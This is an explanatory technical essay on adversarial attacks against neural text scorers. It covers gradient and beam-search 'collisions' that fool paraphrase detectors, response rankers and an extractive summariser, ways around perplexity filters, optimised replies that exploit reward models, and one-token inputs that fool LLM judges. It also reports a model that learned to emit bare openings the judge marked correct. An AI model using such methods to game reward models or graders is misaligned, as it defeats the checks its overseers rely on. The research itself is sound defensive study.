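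No one could type a soft word, but the attacker has a copy of the model and can feed it whatever numbers he likes. And because the weights can change by tiny amounts, he can improve them by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$Z\leftarrow Z+\eta\,\nabla_Z\,S(x,\check c)$$

$Z$ stands for the logits at all positions and $\eta$ is the step size. All logits start at zero, so each position begins as an equal mix of the whole vocabulary.

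This is closer to HotFlip than it looks. Working through the softmax gives the gradient for a single logit:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{t,v}}=\frac{\check c_{t,v}}{\tau}\,(e_v-\bar e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}S$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is the HotFlip estimate with the blend $\bar e_t$ in place of the current word. A word gains weight if moving the blend towards it would raise the score. HotFlip uses one gradient to make one large jump, whereas gradient ascent makes many small moves in all positions at once and recalculates the gradient after each.

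In the toy example, an equal blend of $a$ and $b$ is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which points in the target direction and has a cosine of 1. But the attacker can only submit real words. If he picks the most heavily weighted word, he gets $a$ or $b$, and the score drops to 0.707. The word $c$ scores higher, at 0.894, even though it has no weight in the blend. The most heavily weighted word in a good blend is therefore not always the best real word, so the attacker should rescore several candidates.

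Song and colleagues took 30 steps of size 0.001 with Adam, a standard optimiser that typically moves each number by no more than about the step size per step. In the first round, a logit therefore moves by about 0.03 at most, which changes a word's weight by around 3%. The blends stay close to even, so the useful output of this stage is probably its ranking of the words for each position.

### Returning to real words

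The second stage replaces the soft words with real ones from left to right. At position $t$, the program takes the $K$ words with the highest logits and scores each word $w$ as part of a complete text:

$$S(x,\;c_{1:t-1}\oplus w\oplus\check c_{t+1:T})$$

The positions before $t$ hold real words, and the positions after it hold soft words, which are a rough forecast of the text to come. This is another beam search, which carries the $B$ best partial texts to the next position.

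A program that keeps only the highest-scoring partial text can miss the best full text, as a two-word version of the toy example shows. Let the score be the cosine between $(1,1)$ and the average of the two word embeddings, and let both positions start as equal blends of $a$ and $b$. While the second position is still a blend, putting $c$ in first place scores 0.976, and putting $a$ or $b$ there scores 0.894. A program that keeps only the best option chooses $c$, and can then score at most 0.949, with "$c\,b$". A program that keeps the best two also carries forward $a$ (or $b$, which ties with it) and finds "$a\,b$", which scores the maximum of 1.

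For the paraphrase detector trained on MRPC, $K$ was 30, $B$ was 10 and the text was 20 tokens long. That gives at most 300 candidates per position and about 6,000 for the whole text, a hundredth of the number needed to test every single-token swap once.

If the score might still improve, the program goes back to soft words and starts another round from the text it has just found. It can't simply give each current word a weight of 1 and every other word 0, because the logits are the logarithms of the weights and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. It uses label smoothing instead, which takes a little weight from the current word $c_t$ and shares it among the rest of the vocabulary $\mathcal V$:

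$$\text{weight of } w=\begin{cases}1-\epsilon & \text{if } w=c_t\\[2pt] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal V|-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the current word keeps 90% of the probability and each of the others gets about 0.0003%. Their logits are about −0.1 and −12.6, and 30 small steps can't close that gap, so the current word stays on the shortlist and the gradient determines which 29 others join it. The soft words in later positions are now mostly real words, so the forecasts in the beam search should be better than in the first round.

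The code that Song and colleagues released stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round brings no improvement. It also checks that the text splits back into the same tokens when typed in. This is necessary because different lists of tokens can produce the same string, and the model receives only the list that its own tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) produces. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* attributes much of the poor performance of an earlier HotFlip-based attack to this mismatch. That attack sometimes did worse than pasting in the search query.

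Song and colleagues call the resulting texts aggressive collisions. For the question "How can I slowly lose weight?", the search produced a string that begins "sustain fitness recover bru become bolst Enhanced additional", which the detector classified as a paraphrase with 80.5% confidence. Aggressive collisions beat the HotFlip baseline on every task, but any filter for gibberish would catch most of them.

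### Making the text look probable

To get past such a filter, Song and colleagues add a second goal to the search. A language model $g$ gives each text $c$ a probability $P(c;g)$, and the attacker now looks for

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal X}\;(1-\beta)\,S(x,c)+\beta\,\log P(c;g)$$

The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the search penalises improbable text. Suppose one text has a similarity score of 0.9 and a log-probability of −6, and another has 0.6 and −2. With $\beta=0.05$, the first text has the higher total, 0.555 to 0.47. With $\beta=0.15$, the second does, 0.21 to −0.135. At $\beta=0$, the language model has no effect on the total, so the search is the same as the aggressive search.

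Regularised collisions come from the same two-stage search with this extra goal. Soft words have no probability in the ordinary sense, so the program measures how badly each blend matches the language model's predictions for that position:

$$\Omega=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big(\check c_t,\;P(w_t\mid\check c_{1:t-1};g)\big),\qquad H(p,q)=-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the blend's weight is on words to which the language model assigns high probability. If every soft word were a real word, $\Omega$ would equal $-\log P(c;g)$, so the search should make $\Omega$ small. The published formulas add $\Omega$ to a score that the search maximises, which would favour a large $\Omega$, but the code that Song and colleagues released minimises it. In the released programs for paraphrases and responses, $\Omega$ affects only the gradient steps, and the beam search then ranks real words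 by similarity alone.

They also pad the text with common words. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a long predictable stretch can offset a nonsensical one. If 15 words each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, their perplexity is 10,000. Adding 15 more words with a probability of 1 in 10 each lowers the perplexity of the whole text to about 316.

In the released code, the second half of a regularised collision may contain only the padding words "the", "of", "and", "a" and "to". Against response-suggestion models, the padding takes up the last two-thirds. For example, one dialogue in Persona-Chat includes a speaker who trained as a vet but didn't like it. Its regularised collision starts with eight freely chosen words, "kill veterans and oxygen snarled clearly you were", followed by 17 padding words. The search picks the padding words that raise the similarity score most, so they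 also contribute something to the attack. The text looks even stranger to a human reader than an aggressive collision does.

*SilentRetrieval* penalises perplexity only when it exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau_{\mathrm{ppl}}$, using the term $\lambda\cdot\max(0,\,\mathrm{PPL}-\tau_{\mathrm{ppl}})$. An attacker who knows roughly where a filter's cut-off lies gains nothing by making the text more fluent than the filter requires.

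### Writing a collision word by word

Natural collisions are supposed to read like ordinary prose, and Song and colleagues produce them in a different way. Here a language model writes the text from left to right, as it would normally, while the attack steers its choice of each word. At every step the program looks for the word that maximises

$$(1-\beta)\,S(x,\,c_{1:t-1}\oplus w)+\beta\,\log P(c_{1:t-1}\oplus w;\,g)$$

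The second term takes little compute because a language model gives the probabilities of all possible next words in a single pass. The first term takes much more because the attacked model must be run separately for each word, so the program scores only a shortlist of words.

To draw up the shortlist, the method starts from the language model's logits $\ell_t$ for the next word and adds a correction $\delta_t$, which begins at zero. It treats $\mathrm{softmax}((\ell_t+\delta_t)/\tau)$ as a soft word at the end of the text so far and takes five gradient steps on $\delta_t$ to raise the similarity score. It then takes the $K$ words with the highest corrected logits (128 of them for MRPC), scores each with the formula above and keeps the ten best partial texts. The output is more fluent than that of the two-stage search because the context is always made of real words.

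The correction's five steps of 0.001, at the usual temperature of 0.1, change a word's odds by only about 5%, which will rarely move it far up the ranking. Most of the steering probably comes from rescoring the shortlist. The results for Quora questions support this to some extent. There $\beta$ was 0, so the language model only proposed words, and the attack still produced collisions that the detector accepted, though they were not always fluent. For the question about losing weight, it produced "be able that in less long time it", which the detector accepted with a confidence of 80.2%.

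For the other tasks, $\beta$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.15 for natural collisions and was 0.8 or 0.85 for regularised ones. These values aren't comparable because the two methods apply the language model at different points and on different scales.

The word-by-word method scores each word using only the text up to that point. The released code for paraphrases and responses also keeps the highest-scoring version above a minimum length, even if the sentence is unfinished. Many natural collisions therefore break off mid-sentence. For a sentence about executives who will report to a Mr So, the collision was "in 1989 and joined the new york giants in 1990", which the detector accepted with 81.7% confidence.

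The language model has to use the same vocabulary as the attacked model, so that each logit refers to the same word in both. RoBERTa shares its vocabulary with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, so Song and colleagues used GPT-2 to attack it. For models without such a match, they trained their own language model on Wikipedia articles, which may be why so many of the collisions read like fragments of an encyclopaedia. The vocabularies no longer have to match exactly. *SilentRetrieval* combines a search model with a GPT-2 that splits text differently, by lining up the pieces that cover the same stretch of text.

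### Keeping the text unrelated

A search that only maximises the similarity score could produce a real paraphrase or copy the input. To prevent this, Song and colleagues remove words from the vocabulary before the search begins. They discard all the words in the input except very common ones such as "the". They then run the attacked model on each remaining word alone and discard the 500 to 2,000 words most similar to the input. The search engine they attacked for document retrieval also counts matching keywords. A collision without any query words leaves that part of the score unchanged, so any rise in rank is due to the neural network.

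In the released programs for paraphrase identification and response suggestion, the filter's second step applies only to natural collisions. Aggressive and regularised collisions only have to avoid the input's own words, so closely related words can still appear. The collision for the question about cannabis oil includes "Seller" and "marijuana", and the regularised collision about losing weight includes "fat" and "burner".

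For natural collisions, the released code also excludes the words of the correct paraphrase or reply and, for response suggestion, any word that begins with a word from the input, such as "veterans" when the input contains "vet". Even so, the published natural collision for the dialogue about the vet mentions both an animal and a soldier.

The second step relies on the attacked model to decide which words are related, but the attack assumes that this model judges similarity badly, so the filter will miss related words that the model underrates. Even after related words are removed one by one, the remaining words may still form something relevant when combined. Most of the published collisions are plainly not paraphrases, replies or summaries of their inputs, which is enough for the attack. But a text described as "unrelated" often touches on the topic while making no sense as an answer. A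 model that responds to its topic words is then making a smaller mistake than "unrelated" suggests.

### What a search costs

Song and colleagues report that finding a collision takes 10 to 60 seconds, depending on the length of the input, on one GeForce RTX 2080, a 2018 gaming graphics card. An attacker with one home computer could therefore produce more than a thousand a day. They used the same settings for every input in a task, and they write in the notes with their code that tuning the settings for each input could make the attack stronger.

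Finding a text takes more computation when it has to match many inputs. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran an attack that writes 50-token passages meant to rank highly for a group of search queries. For each passage, the attack ran for up to 5,000 rounds, rescoring 100 candidate words in each, and took about four hours on a much faster data-centre processor.

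Most of that time went on calculating a gradient for every pair of query and passage. For a bi-encoder that compares embeddings by dot product, this is unnecessary. If $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the embeddings of the queries and $p$ is the embedding of the passage, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\cdot p=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\Big)\cdot p$$

The average score over all the queries equals the score against the average of their embeddings, which the attacker can calculate in advance. With this change and better batching, Li and colleagues cut the time to 15 minutes per passage, mostly without making the attack less effective. The shortcut doesn't work for a cross-encoder, which has no separate query embedding to average.

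## How did paraphrase detectors and response-suggestion systems score unrelated text?

Song and colleagues ran these searches against two paraphrase detectors and two response-suggestion models. For each detector, they took 1,000 pairs of paraphrases, from MRPC for BERT and from QQP for RoBERTa. They kept one text from each pair and searched for a collision to replace the other. Both detectors matched the best published results of the time. RoBERTa classified 91.6% of QQP pairs correctly, and BERT had an F1 score of 87.5% on MRPC. (F1 combines the share of paraphrases that a detector finds with the share of pairs it accepts that really are paraphrases.) For response suggestion, Song and colleagues attacked a bi-encoder and a poly-encoder on 1,000 Persona-Chat conversations.

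A collision succeeded against a detector if it scored above 0.5, and against a response-suggestion model if it ranked first among the candidate replies. The table gives success rates in per cent, with average scores in brackets.

| Text | MRPC, BERT | QQP, RoBERTa | Persona-Chat, bi-encoder | Persona-Chat, poly-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True paraphrase or reply | (0.87) | (0.90) | (17.14) | (25.30) |
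| HotFlip baseline | 67.3 (0.60) | 54.8 (0.55) | 78.5 (21.20) | 73.1 (28.82) |
| Aggressive collision | 97.8 (0.93) | 97.3 (0.98) | 99.8 (23.79) | 99.4 (31.94) |
| Regularised collision | 81.0 (0.69) | 91.1 (0.91) | 92.9 (21.66) | 90.7 (29.51) |
| Natural collision | 98.6 (0.78) | 88.8 (0.88) | 86.0 (22.15) | 86.6 (31.10) |

Aggressive collisions scored higher on average than real paraphrases, so any threshold high enough to reject most of them would also have rejected many real paraphrases. Natural collisions passed the MRPC detector slightly more often than aggressive ones, but with a lower average score, 0.78 against 0.93. A collision counted as a success if it scored above 0.5, so a higher threshold would have caught more of the natural collisions.

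The response-suggestion scores are dot products, so only the differences between them are meaningful. On the bi-encoder, aggressive collisions scored 6.65 higher on average than true replies. Under the softmax used to train such models, a reply that scores 6.65 higher than another is $e^{6.65}\approx770$ times as probable. Natural collisions had a higher average score than regularised ones but ranked first less often, so their scores were probably less consistent. The attacks worked at least as well on the poly-encoder as on the bi-encoder.

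Some collisions also contained advertisements. In the conversation with the person who had trained as a vet, the top-ranked reply was "buy vlagra in canadian pharmacy to breath as four ranger color". Others were off the subject. With 83.4% confidence, the detector labelled a text beginning "she is also a member of the united states house of representatives" as a paraphrase of an MRPC sentence about how many shares the stockholders of a company called Legato will receive in a takeover.

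### How unrelated were the collisions?

To check that the collisions were unrelated to their inputs, Song and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. A network like BERT gives every token in both texts an embedding that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then matches each token $c_i$ of a candidate text $c$ with the most similar token $x_j$ of a reference text $x$ and averages the results:

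$$P=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i}\max_j\,\cos(c_i,x_j)$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the candidate. Doing the same for the reference's tokens gives a second average, $R$, and $F=2PR/(P+R)$ combines the two. Song and colleagues used $F$ for paraphrases and $P$ for replies, because a reply is usually much shorter than the conversation before it.

True paraphrases had average BERTScores of 0.66 on MRPC and 0.68 on QQP, while the three kinds of collision averaged between −0.34 and −0.09. The gap was smaller on Persona-Chat, where true replies averaged 0.14 and natural collisions averaged −0.10. True replies scored low because a good reply needn't resemble what came before it.

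Raw BERTScores are rarely negative, even for unrelated texts. Song and colleagues reported negative scores, so they probably used the common rescaled version, $(P-b)/(1-b)$, where $P$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.85, for example, a text with a raw score of 0.82 would get −0.2. On that scale, a negative score means a collision resembles its input less than a random sentence would.

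A low BERTScore doesn't prove that a collision is unrelated to its input, because gibberish also lowers the score. Regularised collisions, which contain long runs of "of" and "to", had the lowest scores on all the tasks, and natural collisions had the highest. Song and colleagues attribute this to the unusual embeddings that networks produce for nonsense. A string could therefore contain several words about the input's topic and still get a low score. BERTScore is also a neural similarity measure, of the same general kind as the models under attack. Its low scores show that a second network didn't rate the texts as similar, but not that a person would see no connection between them.

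Song and colleagues report no human ratings, and some of their published collisions are related to the topic of the input. For example, the aggressive collision for a conversation about pizza starts "safer to eat that". In the same conversation, one speaker says pizza is "not as good as shawarma", and the natural collision begins "not as impressive". Those three words would be a reasonable reply on their own, but the rest of the collision is about "artistic production".

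This matters less for the detectors, because two texts on the same topic are paraphrases only if they mean the same thing. In response suggestion, an unrelated text is harder to tell apart from a clumsy reply, and human ratings would have been more useful there than BERTScore.

### How often does ordinary unrelated text succeed?

A success rate of 98% would mean little if the detector labelled almost any two sentences as paraphrases. This could happen with a detector trained on MRPC. The sentences in every MRPC pair share at least three words, so the training data includes no completely unrelated pairs, and the detector's output on such pairs could be arbitrary. Song and colleagues did not test their detectors on randomly chosen sentences.

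Shi and Huang came close to testing how detectors score unrelated text when they used mismatched pairs as non-paraphrases. Before any editing, BERT rejected 99.6% of the 500 pairs from QQP and all 500 from MRPC. Two older networks rejected at least 97.4%. With no errors in 500 MRPC pairs, BERT's true error rate on such pairs is probably below $3/500$, or 0.6%. Collisions therefore succeeded almost every time against MRPC detectors because of the search, not because the detectors generally accepted unrelated sentences.

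The comparison isn't exact, because Shi and Huang trained their own BERT, whereas Song and colleagues attacked RoBERTa on QQP. The mismatched sentences were also ordinary English, while most collisions were not. A detector might accept random strings of words more often than random sentences, but neither study measured this. It is unlikely that gibberish passes automatically, since HotFlip produced gibberish by choosing each word to raise the score, and 45.2% of its strings still failed against the QQP detector.

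BERT accepted most of these pairs as paraphrases once they shared a few words, but collisions fooled the detectors without repeating any of the input's content words. Literal word overlap therefore can't be the only thing that misleads a detector, although related words, such as "fitness" for a question about losing weight, may have some of the same effect.

The standard Persona-Chat test for response suggestion ranks the true reply against 19 random utterances. Humeau and colleagues' BERT-based bi-encoder failed to rank the true reply first 18.3% of the time, so each random utterance had about a 1% chance of ranking first. In a pool without a true reply, a given random utterance would rank first only 5% of the time, whereas natural collisions ranked first 86% of the time.

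### Replies that reuse the conversation's words

Most response-ranking models are trained to score the true reply above randomly chosen ones, which are easy to reject because they rarely mention the same things as the conversation. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, argue that the models therefore learn to recognise shared content rather than whether a reply makes sense. If so, a fluent but senseless reply that uses words from the conversation should fool them, and an attacker would not need gradients or gibberish.

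The DailyDialog++ dataset can be used to test this. For each conversation, it has five good replies, five random ones and five that crowdworkers wrote to be wrong despite sharing content with the conversation. In one conversation, a man tells Julia that he has proposed to her five times. A crowdworker's wrong reply was "Follow these five tips, and you'll write a winning project proposal every time."

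Gupta and colleagues tested a poly-encoder on this dataset. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) tested cross-encoders built on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a similar pre-trained network. Each model had to find the one good reply among six candidates, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. The table shows each model's percentage of correct choices when the wrong candidates were random and when crowdworkers had written them. The last two columns are for models also trained on crowdworkers' wrong replies.

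| Model | Random candidates | Crowdworkers' candidates | Random, after extra training | Crowdworkers', after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-encoder | 84.9 | 68.4 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| BERT | 86.5 | 67.4 | 87.0 | 95.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.9 | 65.8 | 89.1 | 95.5 |
| ELECTRA | 89.3 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 96.7 |

Without the extra training, all four models did much worse on the crowdworkers' replies. Cross-encoders had no advantage, even though they read the conversation and the reply together. Gupta and colleagues also had a BERT model judge single replies as good or bad, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.8% when crowdworkers had written the bad replies. If half the replies in each test were good, as the dataset's make-up suggests, BERT wrongly accepted about 23 more of every 100 bad replies in the crowdworker test.

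Gupta and colleagues sorted the mistakes by type. Some replies get the time wrong, such as answering "What are you going to do on Monday?" with "Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary." Others would suit the other speaker, as when a candidate asked about their expected starting salary promises extra salary for overtime, which only the employer could offer. Others contradict the conversation or talk about its topic without answering. The models also made the opposite error, giving a low score to "It is supposed to rain this week" as a reply to a concert invitation, presumably because recognising it as an excuse requires some knowledge of concerts and rain.

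The extra training seems to solve the problem, but the last two columns of the table show that the models then found the supposedly harder candidates suspiciously easier to reject than random ones. They had probably learned something about how these crowdworkers write bad replies, as well as what makes a reply bad. Lee and colleagues got almost the same improvement without new human writing. Using nine example conversations, they had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, imitate the crowdworkers' replies, and BERT trained on the imitations scored 93.7% on the crowdworkers' test. This is useful for resisting this type of reply, but it doesn't show that the models would resist others.

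An even simpler trick is to repeat a line from the conversation. Lee and colleagues tested this on Persona-Chat by replacing one wrong candidate reply with a copied line. A model trained with random wrong replies had picked the right reply 81.5% of the time, but this fell to 31.6% because the model ranked the copied line above the right reply in about half of the conversations it was tested on. Training on GPT-3's imitations raised accuracy to 68.4%, but accuracy on random candidates fell to 77.4%.

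Gupta and colleagues rejected semantic collisions as training material because, they said, texts unrelated to the context are easy to classify. This is true of random replies, but collisions can't have been easy for the models that Song and colleagues attacked, which ranked the collisions first 86% to 99.8% of the time. Gupta and colleagues didn't train on collisions, so it remained unknown whether a model could quickly learn to reject them.

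### Programs that write their own replies

A similar weakness appeared in programs that generate replies instead of selecting them. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) edited messages in support chats about the Ubuntu operating system in ways that should change the reply. One edit negated the first verb of each message, and another replaced a word with its opposite, such as "install" with "uninstall". They measured how well the technical verbs in a program's reply matched those in the original human reply. The human reply no longer suited the edited messages, so the match should have got worse.

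Negating the messages sent to a program called VHRED, or swapping words in them for their opposites, barely changed its score. Out of 100, it scored 5.94 on the original messages, 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after the swap, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even scores this low had room to fall, since VHRED scored only 4.25 when Niu and Bansal reworded the messages in ways meant to preserve their meaning. VHRED's replies thus depended more on how a message was worded than on whether it contained a "not", though the rewording also changed many more words than the negation did.

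Niu and Bansal found a more extreme case in a game for two programs. Each program has a private list, for example of friends with their schools and employers, and the two must chat to find the one entry on both lists. Two copies of a program called DynoNet succeeded in 94% of games. When they replaced every word except the names of people, schools and so on with random words, the programs succeeded in 95%. The programs evidently used only the names in each other's sentences.

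This makes some sense, because names carry most of the information in such a game. But it means that a sentence with the right names and no meaning worked as well as a real one. The programs could also point at entries directly, and they won 82% of games when all the words were random. Misleading names lowered the success rate further, to 77%.

### Scoring replies with large language models

Specialised response rankers are still in use. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes one that chooses brief spoken replies. The ranker picked the expected reply more often than Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model that was prompted to choose. Language models can be biased towards particular options in a list, which may have lowered Gemma's accuracy when there were many candidates.

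Large language models are good at rejecting the crowdworkers' wrong replies. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, asked several models with no special training to judge replies from DailyDialog++, and compared them with a small network trained on the dataset. The table shows the percentage of each type of reply that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Good replies | Crowdworkers' wrong replies |
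|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 | 80.4 | 97.4 |
| Gemini | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Claude 3 | 80.8 | 96.1 |
| Small trained network | 91.8 | 90.3 |

The typical error of the 2021 rankers was to accept bad replies that shared words with the conversation, while GPT-4's was to reject good replies, which it did a fifth of the time. The language models may be too strict about replies that are valid but indirect, like the one about rain. These models are old, and their successors probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

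The crowdworkers wrote their replies without seeing any model's scores, however. An attacker who optimises a reply against a particular model can do much more damage, and developers of chatbots have to worry about this even if no outsider attacks them. They often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, which is a network that scores replies to a prompt. It learns from pairs in which people preferred one reply, $y^w$, to another, $y^l$:

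$$P(y^w\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(R(x,y^w)-R(x,y^l)\big)$$

As with Smart Reply, only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly, so its training is in effect a long search for replies that the reward model overrates.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, made this search deliberate. They trained a language model to write bad replies that a target reward model $R_1$ would score highly, using a second reward model $R_2$ as a stand-in for quality. A reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ earned

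$$\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)&\text{if }R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is set so that the second line always gives a lower reward than the first. The writer must therefore first get a higher score from the target than an ordinary answer would. After that, it gains most by lowering the second model's score, because $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Song and colleagues kept collisions unrelated to the input by banning words. Bukharin and colleagues instead kept replies bad by requiring two models to disagree about them, and their method needs only the reward models' scores, without access to the models' weights.

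An attack counted as successful if the target scored the crafted reply above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. When people judged, the attack succeeded in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-weight reward model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. All three were among the best reward models on a public benchmark. Skywork's model gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, much as the Persona-Chat ranker had done with copied lines. Llama-Nemotron gave high scores to some long replies that had gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B did so for some replies without punctuation.

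In a separate experiment with smaller reward models, Bukharin and colleagues made the kind of comparison that Song and colleagues left out, using replies to other prompts as attacks. None of these replies succeeded on 128 test prompts, while the optimised ones succeeded every time. The paraphrase detectors showed the same difference between ordinary unrelated text and optimised text.

People confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Part of the gap could be due to a stricter rule, since Llama 405B had to choose the ordinary reply regardless of which reply it saw first. But Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the crafted replies sometimes fooled Llama 405B as well. If so, using one model to check another's failures can hide them, which is a reason to be cautious about BERTScore too.

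*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that edits that preserve the meaning of the text can also reverse which of two replies a reward model scores higher. This is the ordinary kind of adversarial example, so the same type of model can make both mistakes.

Some very short texts can fool a model on many inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that decide whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, a task close to paraphrase identification. They discovered the problem by accident, when a model they were training began writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these as correct.

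They then tried ten such texts, including a colon and a single blank space, on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these texts 66.2% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%. GPT-4o accepted them 10.4% of the time, OpenAI's o1 0.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9.0%, so the larger model in that family was easier to fool.

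## How can an inserted sentence take over an extractive summary?

Paraphrase detectors and response rankers compare two separate texts, but PreSumm, the summariser that Song and colleagues attacked, scores each sentence in the context of the whole article. An attacker who inserts a sentence therefore adds a candidate for the summary and changes the context in which all the others are scored.

### How PreSumm picks its sentences

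BERT normally outputs a vector for each token, and Liu and Lapata adapted it to output one for each sentence. PreSumm puts a special marker in front of every sentence and gives BERT the whole article at once. The vector at the marker of sentence $i$, written $\phi_i$, then represents that sentence. Two more transformer layers, which also receive each sentence's position in the article, let the sentence vectors influence one another. The score is

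$$S(x,x_i)=\sigma\big(u\cdot f(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n)_i\big)$$

where $x$ is the article, $x_i$ its $i$-th sentence, $f$ the two extra layers and $u$ a list of learned weights. All the sentence vectors enter the formula, so the same sentence can get a different score in another article, or elsewhere in the same one.

Song and colleagues describe this score as the similarity between a sentence and its article, but PreSumm didn't learn it from judgements of similarity. About half of the two-word sequences in the publishers' highlights don't occur in the articles, so the highlights don't show directly which sentences to copy. Liu and Lapata had a program choose, for each training article, the sentences that together best matched the highlights on ROUGE-2. ROUGE is a family of measures that count shared wording:

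$$\text{ROUGE-}N=\frac{2\times\text{number of shared }N\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number in text 1}+\text{number in text 2}}$$

For example, "the dog barked loudly" contains three two-word sequences and "the dog barked" contains two, both of which also appear in the longer phrase, so ROUGE-2 is $4/5=0.8$. PreSumm learned to give the chosen sentences scores near 1 and the rest scores near 0. Its score therefore estimates how likely a sentence is to share wording with a publisher's highlights.

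A sentence's position helps a great deal with this estimate because journalists usually put the main news first. Copying the first three sentences of each article gets a ROUGE-1 score of 40.4 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for PreSumm. Researchers call a model's reliance on opening sentences "lead bias". A smaller network without BERT's pre-training took most of its sentences from the very beginning of the article, while PreSumm spread its choices more widely.

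PreSumm also processes only the first 512 tokens of an article, so an attacker has to insert the collision within them. CNN articles average 761 words and Daily Mail articles 653, so the limit cuts off the end of a typical article.

### The attack on 1,000 articles

Song and colleagues ran their searches on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, looking for a sentence that PreSumm would score highly in each one.

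| Text | Average score | Ranked first (%) | In the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real summary sentences | 0.51 | – | – |
| HotFlip baseline | 0.50 | 67.9 | 96.5 |
| Aggressive collision | 0.69 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Regularised collision | 0.58 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| Natural collision | 0.37 | 30.4 | 77.7 |

PreSumm included every aggressive and regularised collision in its summary, which is normally three sentences long, but no method produced collisions that ranked first every time. The paper's introduction says that PreSumm chose the collisions as the summary "100% of the time", which is true only for those two types, and only if "the summary" means any of the three sentences. A successful collision usually appears with two real sentences, so a reader would see a strange line in an otherwise normal summary.

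HotFlip's strings scored slightly lower on average than real summary sentences, but they ranked first in two-thirds of the articles. Perhaps an inserted string lowers the scores of the sentences around it, which the formula allows. The scores could also differ widely between articles, which the averages wouldn't show. Song and colleagues don't report how the other sentences' scores changed.

The published collisions have little to do with the articles they were inserted into. In a story about how long Britons sleep, the top-ranked sentence began "iec cu franks believe carbon chat fix pay carbon targets". In one about Zayn Malik leaving the band One Direction, it began "bp interest yd £ offering funded fit literacy 2020". Both contain words typical of news about policy and money. PreSumm may have learned that such words often appear in highlights, whatever the article is about. If so, a single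 string might work in many articles, but Song and colleagues searched for a new one each time and don't report reusing any.

### Why near-fluent text did worst

Natural collisions ranked first in only 30.4% of articles, compared with 86% of Persona-Chat conversations. Song and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the reasons here are inferences from their set-up.

A collision faced stronger competition in summarisation than in Persona-Chat, where it competed with one true reply and random utterances. The rival sentences in an article all belong to that article, and several may be good summary sentences. The search was also narrower for summarisation. It kept five partial texts and tried 64 next words for each, or 320 options per step, compared with 1,280 for MRPC and Persona-Chat.

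The ban on the input's own words probably mattered too. A question contains only a few content words, but a news article may contain hundreds, and the published method bans them all. This barely limits a search that can use any other word in the vocabulary, but it limits natural collisions more, because they use only words to which a language model assigns a high probability at that point in the sentence. Regularised collisions also had a language-model penalty, but their first half could still be gibberish, and they ranked first 90.7% of the time.

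Song and colleagues did not insert ordinary sentences from other articles for comparison. If an inserted sentence were no different from the rest, it would reach the top three about 10% to 15% of the time, depending on how many sentences fit into 512 tokens. Natural collisions reached the top three far more often. But Song and colleagues don't report where in the article they inserted the collisions, and lead bias could have helped any sentence placed near the start.

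If all the methods inserted text in the same place, position can't explain the results for aggressive collisions, because natural collisions had the same advantage but ranked first much less often. The lack of a comparison with ordinary inserted sentences matters more for natural collisions, because an ordinary sentence in a good position might also have reached the top three fairly often.

### Making a sentence drop out

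An attacker may instead want to keep a sentence out of a summary. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker who spreads a false story through several news outlets and doesn't want it to appear in the summaries that fact-checkers read. Thota and Nilizadeh tested abstractive summarisers, which write new sentences instead of copying existing ones, on groups of related documents. The attack needed only black-box access.

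Because of lead bias, an attacker knows to target the opening sentences. Thota and Nilizadeh edited important words in the first two or three sentences of the first document, choosing words that also appeared in the original summary. They then checked whether the edited sentences were missing from the new summary. The table gives the percentage missing for groups of news articles, before and after four of their eleven edits. "Look-alikes" means replacing a word's letters with characters that look almost the same, such as a Greek iota for an "i".

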